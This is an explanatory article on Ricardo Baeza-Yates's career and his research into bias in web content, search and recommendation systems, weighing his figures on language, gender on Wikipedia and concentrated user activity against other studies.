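# Ricardo Baeza-Yates's research on bias in web data, search and recommendation

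## Who Baeza-Yates is and what he means by bias

Ricardo Baeza-Yates (born 1961) is a Chilean-Spanish computer scientist who works on search engines, algorithms and web data. He co-wrote *Modern Information Retrieval*, a widely used textbook on search, and since the mid-2000s he has studied how web content misrepresents the people and things it seems to describe. Search engines and recommendation systems (software that proposes films, products or articles to a user) learn from that content and from what users do with it, so a distortion in either can affect everyone who uses them. Baeza-Yates measured some of these distortions himself and relies on colleagues' studies for others.

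He took his doctorate at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 1989, with a thesis on searching text efficiently, and then returned to Chile. He told the Association for Computing Machinery in an interview that Chile had only a handful of people with doctorates in his field (ACM, 2018). He directed the Center for Web Research at the University of Chile until 2005, according to *Ricardo Baeza-Yates' Personal Web Site*. The site also lists TodoCL, a search engine for the whole Chilean web that belonged to a local spin-off company. Such a search engine has to collect every page it can find in a country, and researchers can use that collection to count the links between pages and measure how much text they share. His first studies of skewed web content used measurements of this sort.

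From January 2006 to February 2016 he worked for Yahoo Labs, Yahoo's research arm, first in Barcelona and later in California as vice president of research. He told Lakar Iraizoz (2008), in *Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, that his laboratories studied how people behaved when they searched in order to improve later searches. Users show by their behaviour which pages interest them, he said, and the company uses that information to order results. But people also click on the first result simply because it is first, and an engine that counts these clicks in the page's favour will keep it on top for a reason unrelated to its quality. Observing this at scale requires records of millions of searches, which search companies keep and seldom release.

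In *De Beauchef a Silicon Valley*, a 2025 interview with his former doctoral student Graells-Garrido, Baeza-Yates said this effect led him to study bias. From there, he said, it was natural to look at demographic differences, such as what men and women, or Europeans and South Americans, ask a search engine. His best-known numbers come from his study of user activity, which used four datasets from Twitter, Facebook, Amazon and Wikipedia rather than Yahoo's logs, as listed in his keynote slides (Baeza-Yates, 2016).

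After Yahoo, he was chief technology officer of NTENT, a Californian search company, until 2020. From January 2021 to March 2025, according to his *Brief Curriculum Vitae*, he directed research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, on the university's Silicon Valley campus.

In 2026 he holds several posts. His KTH profile, *Ricardo Alberto Baeza-Yates*, lists part-time professorships at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (since 2025, under WASP, a Swedish research programme on AI and software), Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and the University of Chile. He is also Search Chief Scientist at You.com, a San Francisco search company (speaker biography, Digital Futures' *Workshop on Responsible AI vs. AGI Hype*, 2026). The El Mercurio article *La IA ha aumentado la desigualdad económica y también la brecha digital* (Grupo de Diarios América, September 2026)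 names him as chief scientific officer at Theodora AI, which sells software for detecting and correcting unconscious bias. The Chilean lawyer María José Martabit founded the company, and Microsoft names Baeza-Yates as a co-founder, so he now has a commercial interest in the subject he studies. In May 2025 the Barcelona Supercomputing Center announced him as head of its new AI institute, but his June 2026 biography does not mention the post, so the appointment seems to have come to nothing or at least ended quickly.

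### Three senses of one word

Baeza-Yates uses the word "bias" in three senses. He sets them out most fully in "Bias and the Web", a chapter he wrote with Leena Murgai for the textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (edited by Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2024).

Statistical bias is a systematic deviation of data or an estimate from the true, possibly unknown, distribution. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, and averaging ten readings does not help because they all err in the same direction. If the scale instead varied by up to a kilo either way, it would only be imprecise, and averaging would reduce the error. Formally, an estimate θ̂ of a true value θ has bias E[θ̂] − θ, where E[θ̂] is the average of the estimate over many repetitions. On the web, θ is often hard to know. For example, nobody has a record of what every guest thought of a hotel to compare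 with the reviews that some guests chose to write.

Cultural bias is the inclinations people pick up from the norms and beliefs of their community, which give them an opinion of someone before they meet. For example, an employer might warm to an applicant on hearing which school she attended. Baeza-Yates told Graells-Garrido that he had to learn to restrain the machismo and classism of his own upbringing, and he named classism as a bias to watch for when building AI for his region.

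Cognitive bias affects how people think and decide. Baeza-Yates and Murgai trace it to haste, to information that is too plentiful or too complex to take in, and to the habit of filling gaps with guesses and stereotypes. For example, a shopper late for a train might grab the bottle at eye level without looking at the shelf below.

Cultural and cognitive bias can produce statistical bias, but one cannot identify the cause from the number alone. If few reviews of a clinic come from elderly patients, the reason might be prejudice, small type on the website, or the fact that the clinic treats children. This difficulty recurs in Baeza-Yates's evidence on gender and language.

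He also made the broader claim that all data have a built-in bias, in a talk at the 2016 Web Science conference in Hannover, according to the audience notes of Bruns (2016), *Web Science and Biases in Big Data*. The textbook chapter argues for this on the grounds that somebody must decide which categories exist and that most measurements are proxies for what one really wants to know. This is persuasive about categories and proxies, but it stretches the statistical meaning of bias. The average income in a properly random sample of Chilean households will differ from the true average by chance, even though the sampling method has no statistical bias. The claim is more useful as advice to ask how large a distortion is, in which direction it runs, and relative to what.

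Choosing what to measure bias against is partly a moral question. Baeza-Yates and Murgai observe that equality seems a natural standard for wealth, but that with influence we would expect some people to attract more attention than others, which need not be a problem. "Bias is not wrong by definition," Baeza-Yates said around the time of his 2017 Vienna lecture, which TU Wien Informatics summarises in *Bias in the Web*. He also defends deliberate bias as a remedy. Half of his 32 doctoral graduates are women, a balance he calls affirmative action.

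### Where bias enters, and how it comes back

Baeza-Yates describes the web as a cycle. People publish, the web stores what they published, an algorithm selects and orders it, a screen displays the selection, and people who have read it publish again.

- **People.** Activity bias is the skew that arises because a few users produce most of the content. People without internet access contribute nothing, and many who have access only read.
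- **Data.** Data bias is a distortion already present in the data before any algorithm uses them.
- **Algorithm.** Algorithmic bias is a distortion that the algorithm adds and that was not in its input.
- **Screen.** Presentation bias arises because users can click only on what the system shows them. Position bias is the extra attention an item gets because of its place on the screen or in a ranking.
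- **Back to the web.** Second-order bias returns to the web when people create new content from what a biased system showed them.

The division between data and algorithm is less clear than the list suggests. A company that cannot process all its data draws a sample, which may be skewed even if the full data are not. In 2018 Baeza-Yates told ACM that algorithmic bias included sampling bias, but the table in the 2024 chapter lists sampling under data. An engineer who checks only the raw data and the finished algorithm could miss bias introduced by sampling.

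His own illustration of the circle is a blogger preparing a post. Suppose she searches for pages about whether her city should build cycle lanes. Campaigners and angry motorists wrote most of the pages she might find, while the many residents with mild opinions wrote nothing. If the search engine favours pages with many incoming links, it will place a national newspaper's article above a local resident's careful traffic count, even when the count answers her question better. The screen shows ten results, and she opens the top three.

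Of the three pages, the blogger keeps the two she finds convincing. People tend to choose results that agree with what they already believe, a finding Baeza-Yates and Murgai take from a 2013 study by Ryen White. She copies some quotations, credits and links her sources, and publishes. She has been honest throughout, but when the search engine next collects pages from the web, it finds one more link to the newspaper and one more copy of its sentences, and nothing new for the traffic count. The next person to search for cycle lanes is then a little more likely to start from the same newspaper article.

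The circle enlarges a distortion only if the ranking, the screen or the readers' own choices over-represent the side that already leads. Copying by itself preserves the distortion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 100 pages about the cycle lanes oppose them, but 80% of the top search results do. If 25 new bloggers each write a post that follows the top results, 20 of the new posts oppose the lanes, and the web then holds 80 opposing pages out of 125, or 64%. Had the top results matched the web at 60%, only 15 of the new posts would have opposed the lanes, and the share would have stayed the same. Baeza-Yates and Murgai think the distortion usually grows when nobody intervenes, because pages with more links get more clicks.

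Copying also makes good pages harder to tell from bad ones, and spammers exploit this by lifting text from good pages to make their own look respectable. Personalisation adjusts results to each user's past behaviour, so someone who clicks on one kind of article gets more of the same. This loop is shorter because it changes only what that user sees, not the web's content.

The blogger is an illustration, and the closest thing to direct evidence is a 2008 study of duplicated text on the Chilean web. The full circle dates from May 2016 at the latest, when Bruns recorded it in Hannover, including the users who publish their biased observations back to the web.

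### The works, in order

Baeza-Yates assembled this picture over about twenty years, much of it from studies that he had not presented as research on bias.

- **2005–2007:** studies of national webs, namely "Characteristics of the Web of Spain", "Relationship between Web links and trade" and "Characterization of national Web domains", all with Carlos Castillo and the first and last with further co-authors.
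- **2008:** "Genealogical trees on the Web", with Pereira and Ziviani, on duplicated content.
- **2013:** "Big Data or Right Data?", on choosing data that fit the question.
- **2015:** "Wisdom of the crowd or wisdom of a few?", with Diego Saez-Trumper, on how few users write most of the content.
- **From 2016:** keynotes, among them Hannover in May 2016, Vienna in June 2017 and "Biases in Search and Recommender Systems", on which Search Engine Journal reported.
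- **June 2018:** "Bias on the Web", in *Communications of the ACM*.
- **October 2018:** an article for businesses on the uses of small data, Baeza-Yates (2018), *BIG, small or Right Data*.
- **2024:** "Bias and the Web", the textbook chapter with Murgai.
- **2025–2026:** "A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation" and a paper on credit scoring, both in KTH's *Publikationer av Ricardo Alberto Baeza-Yates*.

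The June 2018 article, an eight-page survey for a general audience of computer scientists, is the usual entry point. It gives more attention to why each bias matters than to the methods behind the numbers, which are explained in the studies it cites. The 2024 chapter is a revised and longer version that includes material from a 2023 work by Murgai and adds sections on disinformation, language, images and the people who write software. It also renames activity bias "engagement bias" and presentation bias "exposure bias", without changing their meanings.

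In 2018 Baeza-Yates wrote that each program "probably" encodes the cultural and cognitive biases of its creators. The 2024 chapter replaces "probably" with "inevitably", which is a stronger claim. Both versions cite an experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same problem, and the chapter reports that they arrived at different solutions. This shows that analysts' choices matter, but not that prejudice shaped those choices. The chapter adds two newer studies, one finding that developers' cognitive biases passed into their code and the other that developers' errors correlate within communities. These studies strengthen the case for "probably", but "inevitably" would need much more evidence.

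In his lectures, as in the article, Baeza-Yates presents his own measurements alongside other people's, and a listener can easily lose track of whose are whose. On one slide of his 2016 keynote, he credits Wu, Hofman, Mason and Watts with the finding that a tiny fraction of Twitter users attracts almost half of all attention, then introduces his own work with Saez-Trumper on who produces the content. Bruns's notes combine the two without attributing either. Baeza-Yates did the national web studies, the duplication study and the counts of user activity, each with co-authors. The figures on women's biographies in Wikipedia come from Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer; the work on gender stereotypes in language models' word associations is by Bolukbasi and colleagues; and the eye-tracking images of search pages are from the marketing firm Mediative.

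## Choosing data that fit the question

Baeza-Yates's advice to people who build on web data begins with the choice of dataset. He presented it in May 2013 at a data-management workshop in Mexico, in the paper "Big Data or Right Data?" (dblp, *AMW 2013*), and restated it for business readers in 2017 and 2018. He defines big data as collections of terabytes or more from sources such as social media, phones and sensors. Right data, big or small, are data whose scope, quality and size fit the question.

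In the 2018 version, Baeza-Yates tells companies to ask, in order, which type of data they need, how much of it they need, and what they can best do with the data they already hold. Suppose a city wants to know which of its libraries should open on Sundays. It needs to hear from people who might come on a Sunday, including those who never come now because they work all week, and a few hundred answers per neighbourhood might be enough. The city already has ten years of loan records. If it starts from those because there are millions of them, it will learn which branches are already busy rather than which should open on Sundays.

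Baeza-Yates, in *Big Data or Small Data?* (2017), had already listed five checks for judging a dataset, which he later credited to the geographer Rob Kitchin. Applied to the library, they look like this:

- Scope: how fully do the data cover the problem? Loan records miss everyone who comes to read the newspapers and borrows nothing.
- Resolution and identity: how fine-grained are the data, and how well can one identify each item? Monthly totals cannot show whether Saturday afternoons are crowded.
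- Relations: how easily can one join the data to other datasets through a common field? A branch's postcode would link loans to bus timetables.
- Flexibility: how easily can one add fields or more data? The city can put a new question in next month's survey, but not in the loans of 2019.
- Privacy: how do the data relate to people? A list of borrowed books can reveal an illness.

None of the five covers who produced the data. Scope comes closest, but a file can contain every loan and still leave out the people the city wants to reach. Among his follow-up questions, Baeza-Yates asks whether the data are biased and how one could then compare results with other people's. For web data, the question of bias should be among the first three.

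### Small data and the case for scale

His case for small data is partly practical. Most companies will never have big data, and many that could collect it cannot afford the specialists. People can also read and interpret a small dataset, which makes mistakes easier to notice. His most persuasive argument is that mental illnesses and learning disorders differ so much from person to person that an algorithm trained on one patient's data may be wrong about another. The best training data therefore come from the same patient, and the amount will always be limited.

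Other parts of his argument are weaker. He lists completeness among the advantages of small data, but a table in the same article gives their scope as "partial" and that of big data as "exhaustive". He cites only his own 2013 paper for the claim that small data are the right data in most cases. He also concedes that "sometimes the solution is just more data", and that small datasets are usually insufficient for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

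That concession has become more important. For years, developers improved language models by training larger ones on more text, and a few thousand well-chosen sentences would not have taught the models Portuguese, chemistry and tax law. But developers also filter that text, and afterwards adjust the model with a far smaller set of selected examples. A company with little data can now start from a model that someone else trained on a lot. This eases the problem Baeza-Yates described in 2018, and it makes the choice of the small set matter more. In a 2019 talk, according to the FAST Foundation's *Dr. Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, he said that the real challenge was machine learning for small data. He was right that most companies lacked big data, but he underrated how far other people's data could make up for that.

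How much data one needs also depends on how rare the thing of interest is. To estimate the share p of searches that consist of a particular query, with a relative error e, one needs roughly

n = z²(1 − p) / (p e²)

randomly chosen searches, where z sets the confidence (1 for about 68%, 1.645 for 90%). For a query that makes up 10% of all searches, a 10% error and 90% confidence, n is about 2,400. For a query that makes up one search in 10,000, it is about 2.7 million. No small dataset is the right one for that job.

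The slides of his 2017 Vienna lecture, published by TU Wien Informatics, contain a version of this calculation. For the common query, they give 2,342 searches by a refined method and 900 by the standard formula. However, the 900 assumes z = 1, while the refined figure is for 90% confidence. Almost all of the difference comes from the higher confidence level rather than the refinement.

As with the biased bathroom scale, more data reduce only random error. If a sample estimates a share p with bias b, its expected squared error is b² + s(1 − s)/n, where s is the share among the people the sample actually reaches, and only the second term shrinks as n grows. According to Bruns's notes, Baeza-Yates complained in Hannover that researchers extrapolate from Twitter users to whole populations. Suppose 60% of a city's residents want Sunday opening, but only 50% of those who post about it do. A random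 survey of 1,000 residents will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, while a sample of posts will be off by ten points whether it contains one million or ten million.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

Even data that fit the question can lead analysts to different answers. Baeza-Yates's example is the 29-team experiment that he also cites in "Bias on the Web". The teams, with 61 analysts in total, used the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. In his 2017 article he wrote that 20 teams proved the hypothesis and the rest rejected it. He took this as a sign that bias may come mainly from how people handle data, and less from the data themselves.

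Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), who ran the experiment, reported in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* that 20 teams found statistically significantly higher odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, and nine found no significant relationship. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. "Rejected" is too strong a word for the nine teams' results, because failing to rule out chance doesn't show that referees treat everyone alike. The estimates did vary a lot, with odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, which means the odds of a red card were about 31% higher for darker-skinned players.

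This spread does not show whether the teams share a bias. Each estimate can be written as θ + b + uᵢ, where θ is the true effect, b is an error that all the teams share, and uᵢ is team i's own deviation. Subtracting one team's estimate from another's removes both θ and b, so comparing teams measures only how much they scatter. All 29 could have agreed and been wrong together, for instance because the data left out something that affects red cards, or they could have scattered evenly around the truth.

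Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the variation, which is some evidence against treating each uᵢ as a bias arising from a team's background. The teams clearly differed in method, using 21 different combinations of covariates (other factors, such as a player's position, that an analysis takes into account).

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the project and attributed most of the divergence to an unclear research question, which teams interpreted differently. One team might ask whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, and another whether referees punish them more for the same foul. If defenders get more red cards and dark-skinned players are more often defenders, an analyst should ignore position for the first question and adjust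 for it for the second, so two teams can report different numbers and both be right. This finding supports Baeza-Yates's remark about bias less than it supports his advice to settle the question before choosing the data.

Later work suggests that the disagreement was not due to chance. Breznau, Auer and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave one hypothesis to 73 teams. They stress the idiosyncratic decisions analysts make, consciously or not, as distinct from systematic bias. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) largely answers the objection that such projects pick topics on which analysts have no agreed method, because it covers a stratified random sample of 100 published studies, each independently reanalysed at least five times. The nearly 500 analysts often came to different conclusions,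 according to the Max Planck Society's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026).

Still, nobody has shown that analysts' choices distort results more than the data do. Baeza-Yates labelled the experiment "professional bias" on his last Vienna slide and concluded that we should focus on small data. That doesn't follow either, because every team had the same dataset, so its size never varied.

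### Over-represented compared with whom?

A share of the data is biased only relative to a reference population, the group it is compared with. Baeza-Yates's clearest example is English on the web. Search Engine Journal's *Understanding Biases in Search & Recommender Systems* cites his 2019 keynote for the figures that 55.4% of the content on the top million websites was in English, while about 27% of internet users spoke it. Both figures come from a 2012 post on the Language Connect blog. His 2018 article "Bias on the Web" instead compares English content with the world population, of whom about 13% speak English and 5% speak it as their first language.

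| Reference population | Share with English | Over-representation of English at 55.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users who speak English | 27% | 2.1 times |
| People in the world who speak English | 13% | 4.3 times |
| People in the world who speak it natively | 5% | 11.1 times |

English is overrepresented on the web by a factor of two, four or eleven, depending on the comparison. The first row suits the question of whether users can find pages they are able to read. The second suits questions about all of humanity, including people who are offline. The third shows the largest imbalance but is the hardest to use, because many people write web pages in English even though it is not their first language.

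The 55.4% is disputed. OBDILCI's *English@Web*, from an observatory that has measured languages on the internet since 1998, puts English at around 20% of web pages. It attributes the usual figure of 50 to 60% to W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology and, by OBDILCI's account, assigns each website a single language. OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* uses the example of a web with five sites and 62 pages, of which 25 pages, or 40%, are in English. One site is entirely in English, two are multilingual with some English, and two have no English. Counting sites instead of pages, and treating the multilingual sites as English, raises the share to three in five, or 60%.

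OBDILCI also argues that W3Techs's numbers are implausible because a language's share of content seldom falls below half its share of users. This assumes that the web is not badly skewed, which is the question in dispute. OBDILCI has better evidence from Netsweeper, a software company that appears to count pages instead of sites. Netsweeper examined 15 billion pages and also arrived at a figure between 20 and 30%.

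The current W3Techs figure for English is lower than the one Baeza-Yates used. W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) gives 47.8% for the top million sites in May 2026 and 59.8% for the top thousand. W3Techs' yearly figures do not show a steady decline. In *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English rises from 51.2% in 2018 to 63.6% in 2022, then falls to 49.3% by 2025. German falls from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and is back at 5.9% in 2026. German's actual share of the web is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds and then recovered, so the sample or the method probably changed.

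The share of internet users who speak English has also changed. OBDILCI puts it at 27.3% in 2011 and 15.79% in 2024, but the 2024 total counts a bilingual person once for each language. If each person is counted once, OBDILCI's 1.19 billion English speakers online are about 23% of the roughly 5.1 billion people connected. Compared with that 23%, English is still over-represented about twofold in W3Techs's count of sites, but not at all in OBDILCI's count of pages. Mozilla's Internet Health Report, which once published the comparison of 50% with 25%, later described such numbers as likely to be flawed.

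In his own studies of links between countries, Baeza-Yates compares the links with trade. With Castillo and López, he counted the links from Spanish websites to each foreign country and compared them with Spain's exports there. The correlation was above 0.8 after they excluded countries that had sold the use of their domain endings, such as Micronesia's .fm. With Castillo, he found correlations from 0.6 for Brazil to 0.9 for the United Kingdom. He calls this economic bias. The links are uneven relative to each country's population but roughly in line with trade. The correlation doesn't show that trade causes the links, since a large, rich neighbour attracts both exports and links.

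In September 2026 he used the widest reference population, the world's population. He told El Mercurio, in the interview republished by Grupo de Diarios América, that half the planet cannot use generative AI because people have no internet, do not speak a popular language, and so on. He did not say how many people each reason excludes. If 63% of the world is online, as OBDILCI estimates, lack of a connection accounts for 37 of his 50 percentage points, and language and other barriers would have to account for the other 13. That is possible, but the language part of the claim needs its own evidence.

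### Women's biographies on Wikipedia

Baeza-Yates's evidence on gender comes mainly from Wikipedia. *First Women, Second Sex* (Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer, 2015) examined 893,380 biographies from the 2014 English Wikipedia. An earlier project had inferred each subject's gender from words such as "he" and "her". Only 15.5% of the biographies were about women. The share was 35% for royalty, 25% for artists, 9% for scientists and under 2% for military people. Women's share was above the overall average for every birth year from 1943 on.

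They then compared how the articles describe men and women. The summary box beside the text listed a spouse for 6.86% of women and 1.56% of men. Most differences in these boxes could be explained without bias. For example, athletes' boxes have fields for teams, and most athletes in the data are men. They found no such explanation for the difference in listed spouses. They considered whether artists might be more likely to marry someone notable, but noted that the largest group of biographies with a spouse belonged to no specific profession.

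To compare the language, they scored how strongly each word w is associated with a gender c, using pointwise mutual information, log[p(c, w) / (p(c)p(w))]. The score is zero if the word is equally common in biographies of men and women. "Actress", "her husband" and "first woman" were among the words most associated with women, while football terms dominated the men's list. They also compared 20 categories of words in the articles' introductions. Two differed significantly: words about thinking were more frequent for men and sexual words for women. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such result, and the result for thinking only just met the threshold. The evidence for the sexual category is stronger, but its most frequent word is "love", so the label makes the content sound worse than it is. The authors report more similarities than differences.

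The network result matters most for search. PageRank, the basis of Google's first ranking, scores a page by the links it receives, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. Based on the numbers of men and women, men's biographies would be expected to hold 5.41 times the total PageRank of women's, but they held 6.55 times. Graells-Garrido and colleagues compared this with artificial networks made by shuffling the links. When each article kept its number of incoming links, the ratio was 5.75, so the fact that men's articles receive more links explains only about 30% of the excess. The rest depends on which articles link to which. Articles about men pointed to women in just 10% of cases. A search engine that ranks by links would push women's biographies further down.

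Commenting on this study, Baeza-Yates says that biographies show a small positive bias towards women. His 2018 article reports that just under 12% of biography editors are women, against 4% in geography and 11% of all editors who state their gender publicly. If he is comparing biography editors with all editors, the difference is less than one percentage point, and he admits that women may be less likely to state their gender. If he means that women are 15.5% of the subjects but only 11% of the editors, the gap is larger, but it disappears if 16% of editors are women. Graells-Garrido and colleagues use that figure, from a 2013 estimate by Hill and Shaw that corrects for who answers surveys.

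Editors are an odd benchmark in any case, because an encyclopedia should cover notable people regardless of who writes it. Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, instead used three lists of notable people and found that Wikipedia covered the women on them slightly better than the men, but the difference was not significant. However, one list, Pantheon, includes only people with articles in more than 25 language editions of Wikipedia, and another, Freebase, draws partly on Wikipedia, so neither is well suited to identifying whom Wikipedia leaves out. The third, of eminent artists and scientists before 1950, contains 88 women among about 4,000 people, and a list that strict may include only women famous enough that any encyclopedia would cover them.

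In *Women Through the Glass Ceiling*, a follow-up that shares two authors with *First Women, Second Sex*, Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016) tested whether women face a higher bar for inclusion. If they do, fewer women will get in, but those who do should be more notable on average than the men. The researchers measured notability by how many language editions have an article on a person and how widely people search for the name on Google, and found that women were slightly more notable. The shortage of women was also greater among locally known people, where editors have more discretion, than among worldwide stars. Among the 20 largest editions, women's share of biographies ranged from 13.2% in German to 22.6% in Korean.

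This is better evidence of bias than the 15.5% alone, which could reflect only the centuries in which few women could become generals or professors. The higher bar may come from Wikipedia's editors or from the newspapers and books they rely on, and the authors say their analysis cannot separate the two.

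## Measuring how few users write most of the content

Someone who has found data that fit a question still has to find out who wrote them. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015), in *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, did this for Facebook, Twitter and Amazon with a count that anyone can repeat:

1. Fix a period.
2. Count the posts of each active user, meaning everyone who posted at least once in that period.
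3. Sort the users from most posts to fewest.
4. Add up the posts from the top until the total reaches half of all posts.

The top contributors, whom the paper calls "wise users", are the smallest group of active users who together wrote at least half the posts. If the n active users wrote x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ posts, the number of top contributors is the smallest k for which x₁ + … + x_k is at least half the total. The result is their share of active users, k/n.

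Suppose that ten members of a neighbourhood forum write 100 posts in a week: 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1. The busiest member writes fewer than half of the posts, but the two busiest together write 60, so those two people, or 20% of the active users, are the top contributors. If another 30 members only read, the same two people are 5% of the membership.

| Dataset | Period | Active users | Top contributors | Share |
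|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, New Orleans | 1 year | 7,663 | 906 | 11.8% |
| Facebook, New Orleans | 3 years | 38,144 | 2,591 | 6.8% |
| Twitter | 1 week | 3,979,668 | 231,620 | 5.8% |
| Twitter | 3 months | 12,183,943 | 294,230 | 2.4% |
| Amazon film reviews | 15 years | 889,176 | about 35,600 | 4% |

The Facebook posts are messages that users left on each other's walls between 2006 and 2008. The Twitter data contain almost every tweet from March to May 2009, although Baeza-Yates's 2018 article dates them to 2011. The authors say the cut-off at half is arbitrary, but they expect other cut-offs to give similar results because activity roughly follows a power law. On Twitter, the number of users with x tweets fell approximately as x^−2.1, so each doubling of x cut the number of users to about a quarter.

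### What moves the percentage

The share of top contributors among active users depends heavily on the period measured. Suppose that in the forum's second week the same two people again write 60 posts, and eight newcomers write the other 40. Over both weeks, the two are still the top contributors, but there are now 18 active users instead of 10, so their share drops from 20% to 11% even though they post just as much each week. Similarly, on Twitter, the number of active users tripled between the one-week and three-month counts, while the number of top contributors grew by only 27%.

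The result also depends on who counts as a user. About 71% of Twitter's 42 million accounts posted nothing in the three months, so the top contributors are 2.4% of the accounts that posted but only 0.7% of all accounts. An account also need not be a person. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) reports Reddit accounts that posted around ten million comments a month, or about four every second. It also reports that activity was more unequal in larger communities, which makes it hard to compare a city's Facebook network with all of Twitter.

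Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper considered Amazon's 4% similar to the results for Facebook and Twitter, and took this as a sign that people generate content in comparable ways on all three. But the Amazon figure covers 15 years and the Twitter figure covers three months. Twitter's share over 15 years would probably have been far below 2.4%, so the similarity is partly due to the different lengths of time measured.

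The researchers could also study quality in Amazon's data, because readers can mark a review as helpful. About 64% of the reviews had helped at least one reader, and 2.5% of users wrote half of these. The researchers conclude that quality is spread almost equally among users and that active users write more good reviews only because they write more, but their own result suggests otherwise. If every review had the same chance of a helpful vote, the share of users who wrote half of the helpful reviews would have stayed near 4%. Prolific reviewers must have earned such votes more often, either because they wrote better reviews or because more people saw them.

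In his 2018 article, Baeza-Yates wrote that it made no sense for 4% of people to write half the reviews voluntarily. He suspected something else was going on, and took Amazon's campaign against paid fake reviews, which began in October 2015, as confirmation. However, half of nearly 8 million reviews divided among 35,600 people is about 110 each over as long as 15 years, which a keen filmgoer could manage. The skew is therefore not evidence of fake reviews, though some of the reviews may well have been fake.

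Baeza-Yates's general explanation of activity bias is the principle of least effort, associated with the linguist George Zipf, under which many people do a little and a few do a lot. He adds a "shame effect", by which most people do slightly more than the minimum to avoid embarrassment. His evidence is a graph of links on British web pages, where the number of pages falls slowly up to about 12 links and steeply after that. However, a standard navigation menu with a dozen links would also produce such a bend, even without a shame effect.

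The datasets were already old in 2015, as the authors admit, but newer data also show strong concentration. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) found that a small share of users or posts accounted for a disproportionate share of interactions. Concentration was similar across topics on the same platform, which suggests that a platform's design or its user base matters more than the topic.

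### Are they always the same people?

Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that 653 (72%) of the 906 top contributors in the first year of their Facebook data were also top contributors over all three years. On Twitter, 83% of the first week's top contributors were also top contributors over all three weeks. These figures overstate stability, because the longer periods seem to include the shorter ones. Someone who wrote 300 tweets in the first week and none afterward could still be a top contributor for all three weeks. A fairer test would compare separate weeks. Wikipedia's group of top editors appears to be less stable. The researcher Sorin Matei told Vice that roughly 40% of the most active 1% of editors drop out about every five weeks.

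Top contributors also had more connections. On Twitter they averaged 1,724 followers, compared with 82 for other active users, and on Facebook they averaged 101 friends, compared with 29. The authors call them "a highly connected elite" because the share of possible links that existed was about 29 times higher among Twitter's top contributors than among the rest.

Popularity alone can explain why top contributors followed so many of one another. In the study, an average active user followed about 56 other active users. More than 35% of follow links went to top contributors, so one would expect an average user to follow about 20 of them. Top contributors followed about 21 others in their group, so there is no sign here that they particularly sought each other out.

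### The digital desert

Baeza-Yates uses the term "digital desert" for published content that nobody sees. To estimate its size on Twitter, he and Saez-Trumper counted the tweets of users without followers. These users made up 0.06% of top contributors and 20.58% of other active users, and they wrote 1.11% of all tweets. The true share of unseen tweets is probably higher, because followers miss tweets too. However, 1.11% is not a strict minimum, because strangers could still find these tweets by searching, though Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper thought the tweets were unlikely to appear near the top of any results.

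For Wikipedia, they took the 1,350,554 English articles that someone had created or edited in May 2014 and checked which had visits in June. They found that 31% had none and call this an upper bound, since some of those articles may have had readers in May or July. But the figure could also be too low, because the visits include those of bots. If a tenth of the visited articles had only bots as visitors, about 38% of the articles had no human visitor in June. A person who did open the page may also never have reached the new text.

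In 2018 Baeza-Yates used the two results to estimate that the digital desert makes up between 1% and 31% of the web, probably in the lower half of that range. However, nobody has measured it for the whole web. One figure is a share of tweets and the other a share of encyclopedia articles, and neither limits what the share might be for blogs, shops or forums.

### Who writes Wikipedia

The 2015 paper takes its Wikipedia figures from other people's counts. The top 10,000 editors made 33% of the edits to the English edition, and the 2,005 most prolific authors created half of its almost 4.5 million articles. There were 20.8 million registered editors, so the 10,000 were just under 0.05% of them (the paper gives 0.04%) and the 2,005 were just under 0.01%.

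The 2018 article instead says that 0.04% of registered editors, or about 2,000 people, posted the first version of half the entries. But 0.04% of 20.8 million registered editors is more than 8,000 people. Baeza-Yates appears to have combined the percentage for edits with the number of people for articles. The correct share is about 0.01%, so the error overstates it about fourfold and makes article creation look less concentrated than it was.

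The paper's source is Rutherford's *The few who write Wikipedia* (2014), an article in the encyclopedia's community newspaper. Rutherford reported that 10,000 editors and more than 850 bots together made 45% of edits. The bots made 12%, which leaves the 33% made by the editors. He also found that 3,000 people had created 55% of the articles and 5,000 had created 60%, which is consistent with 2,005 people having created half. In the discussion below the article, Denny Vrandečić, the founder of Wikidata, called the 20 million registered users a red herring and guessed that the number of real contributors was one or two orders of magnitude smaller. On his guess, the 2,005 would be between 0.1% and 1% of contributors. This range is fairer to compare with the figures for Facebook, Twitter and Amazon, because the study left out everyone who had posted nothing on those sites.

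A more serious problem is that creating an article is not the same as writing it. The programmer Aaron Swartz, in *Raw Thought, Raw Nerve*, noted that Wikipedia's article on the actor Alan Alda began as two sentences and had gone through nearly 400 edits by September 2006. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales had been telling audiences that 524 people, 0.7% of users, made over half of all edits. Swartz thought edits were the wrong thing to count, so he wrote a program that measured how many letters each person had contributed to an article's current version.

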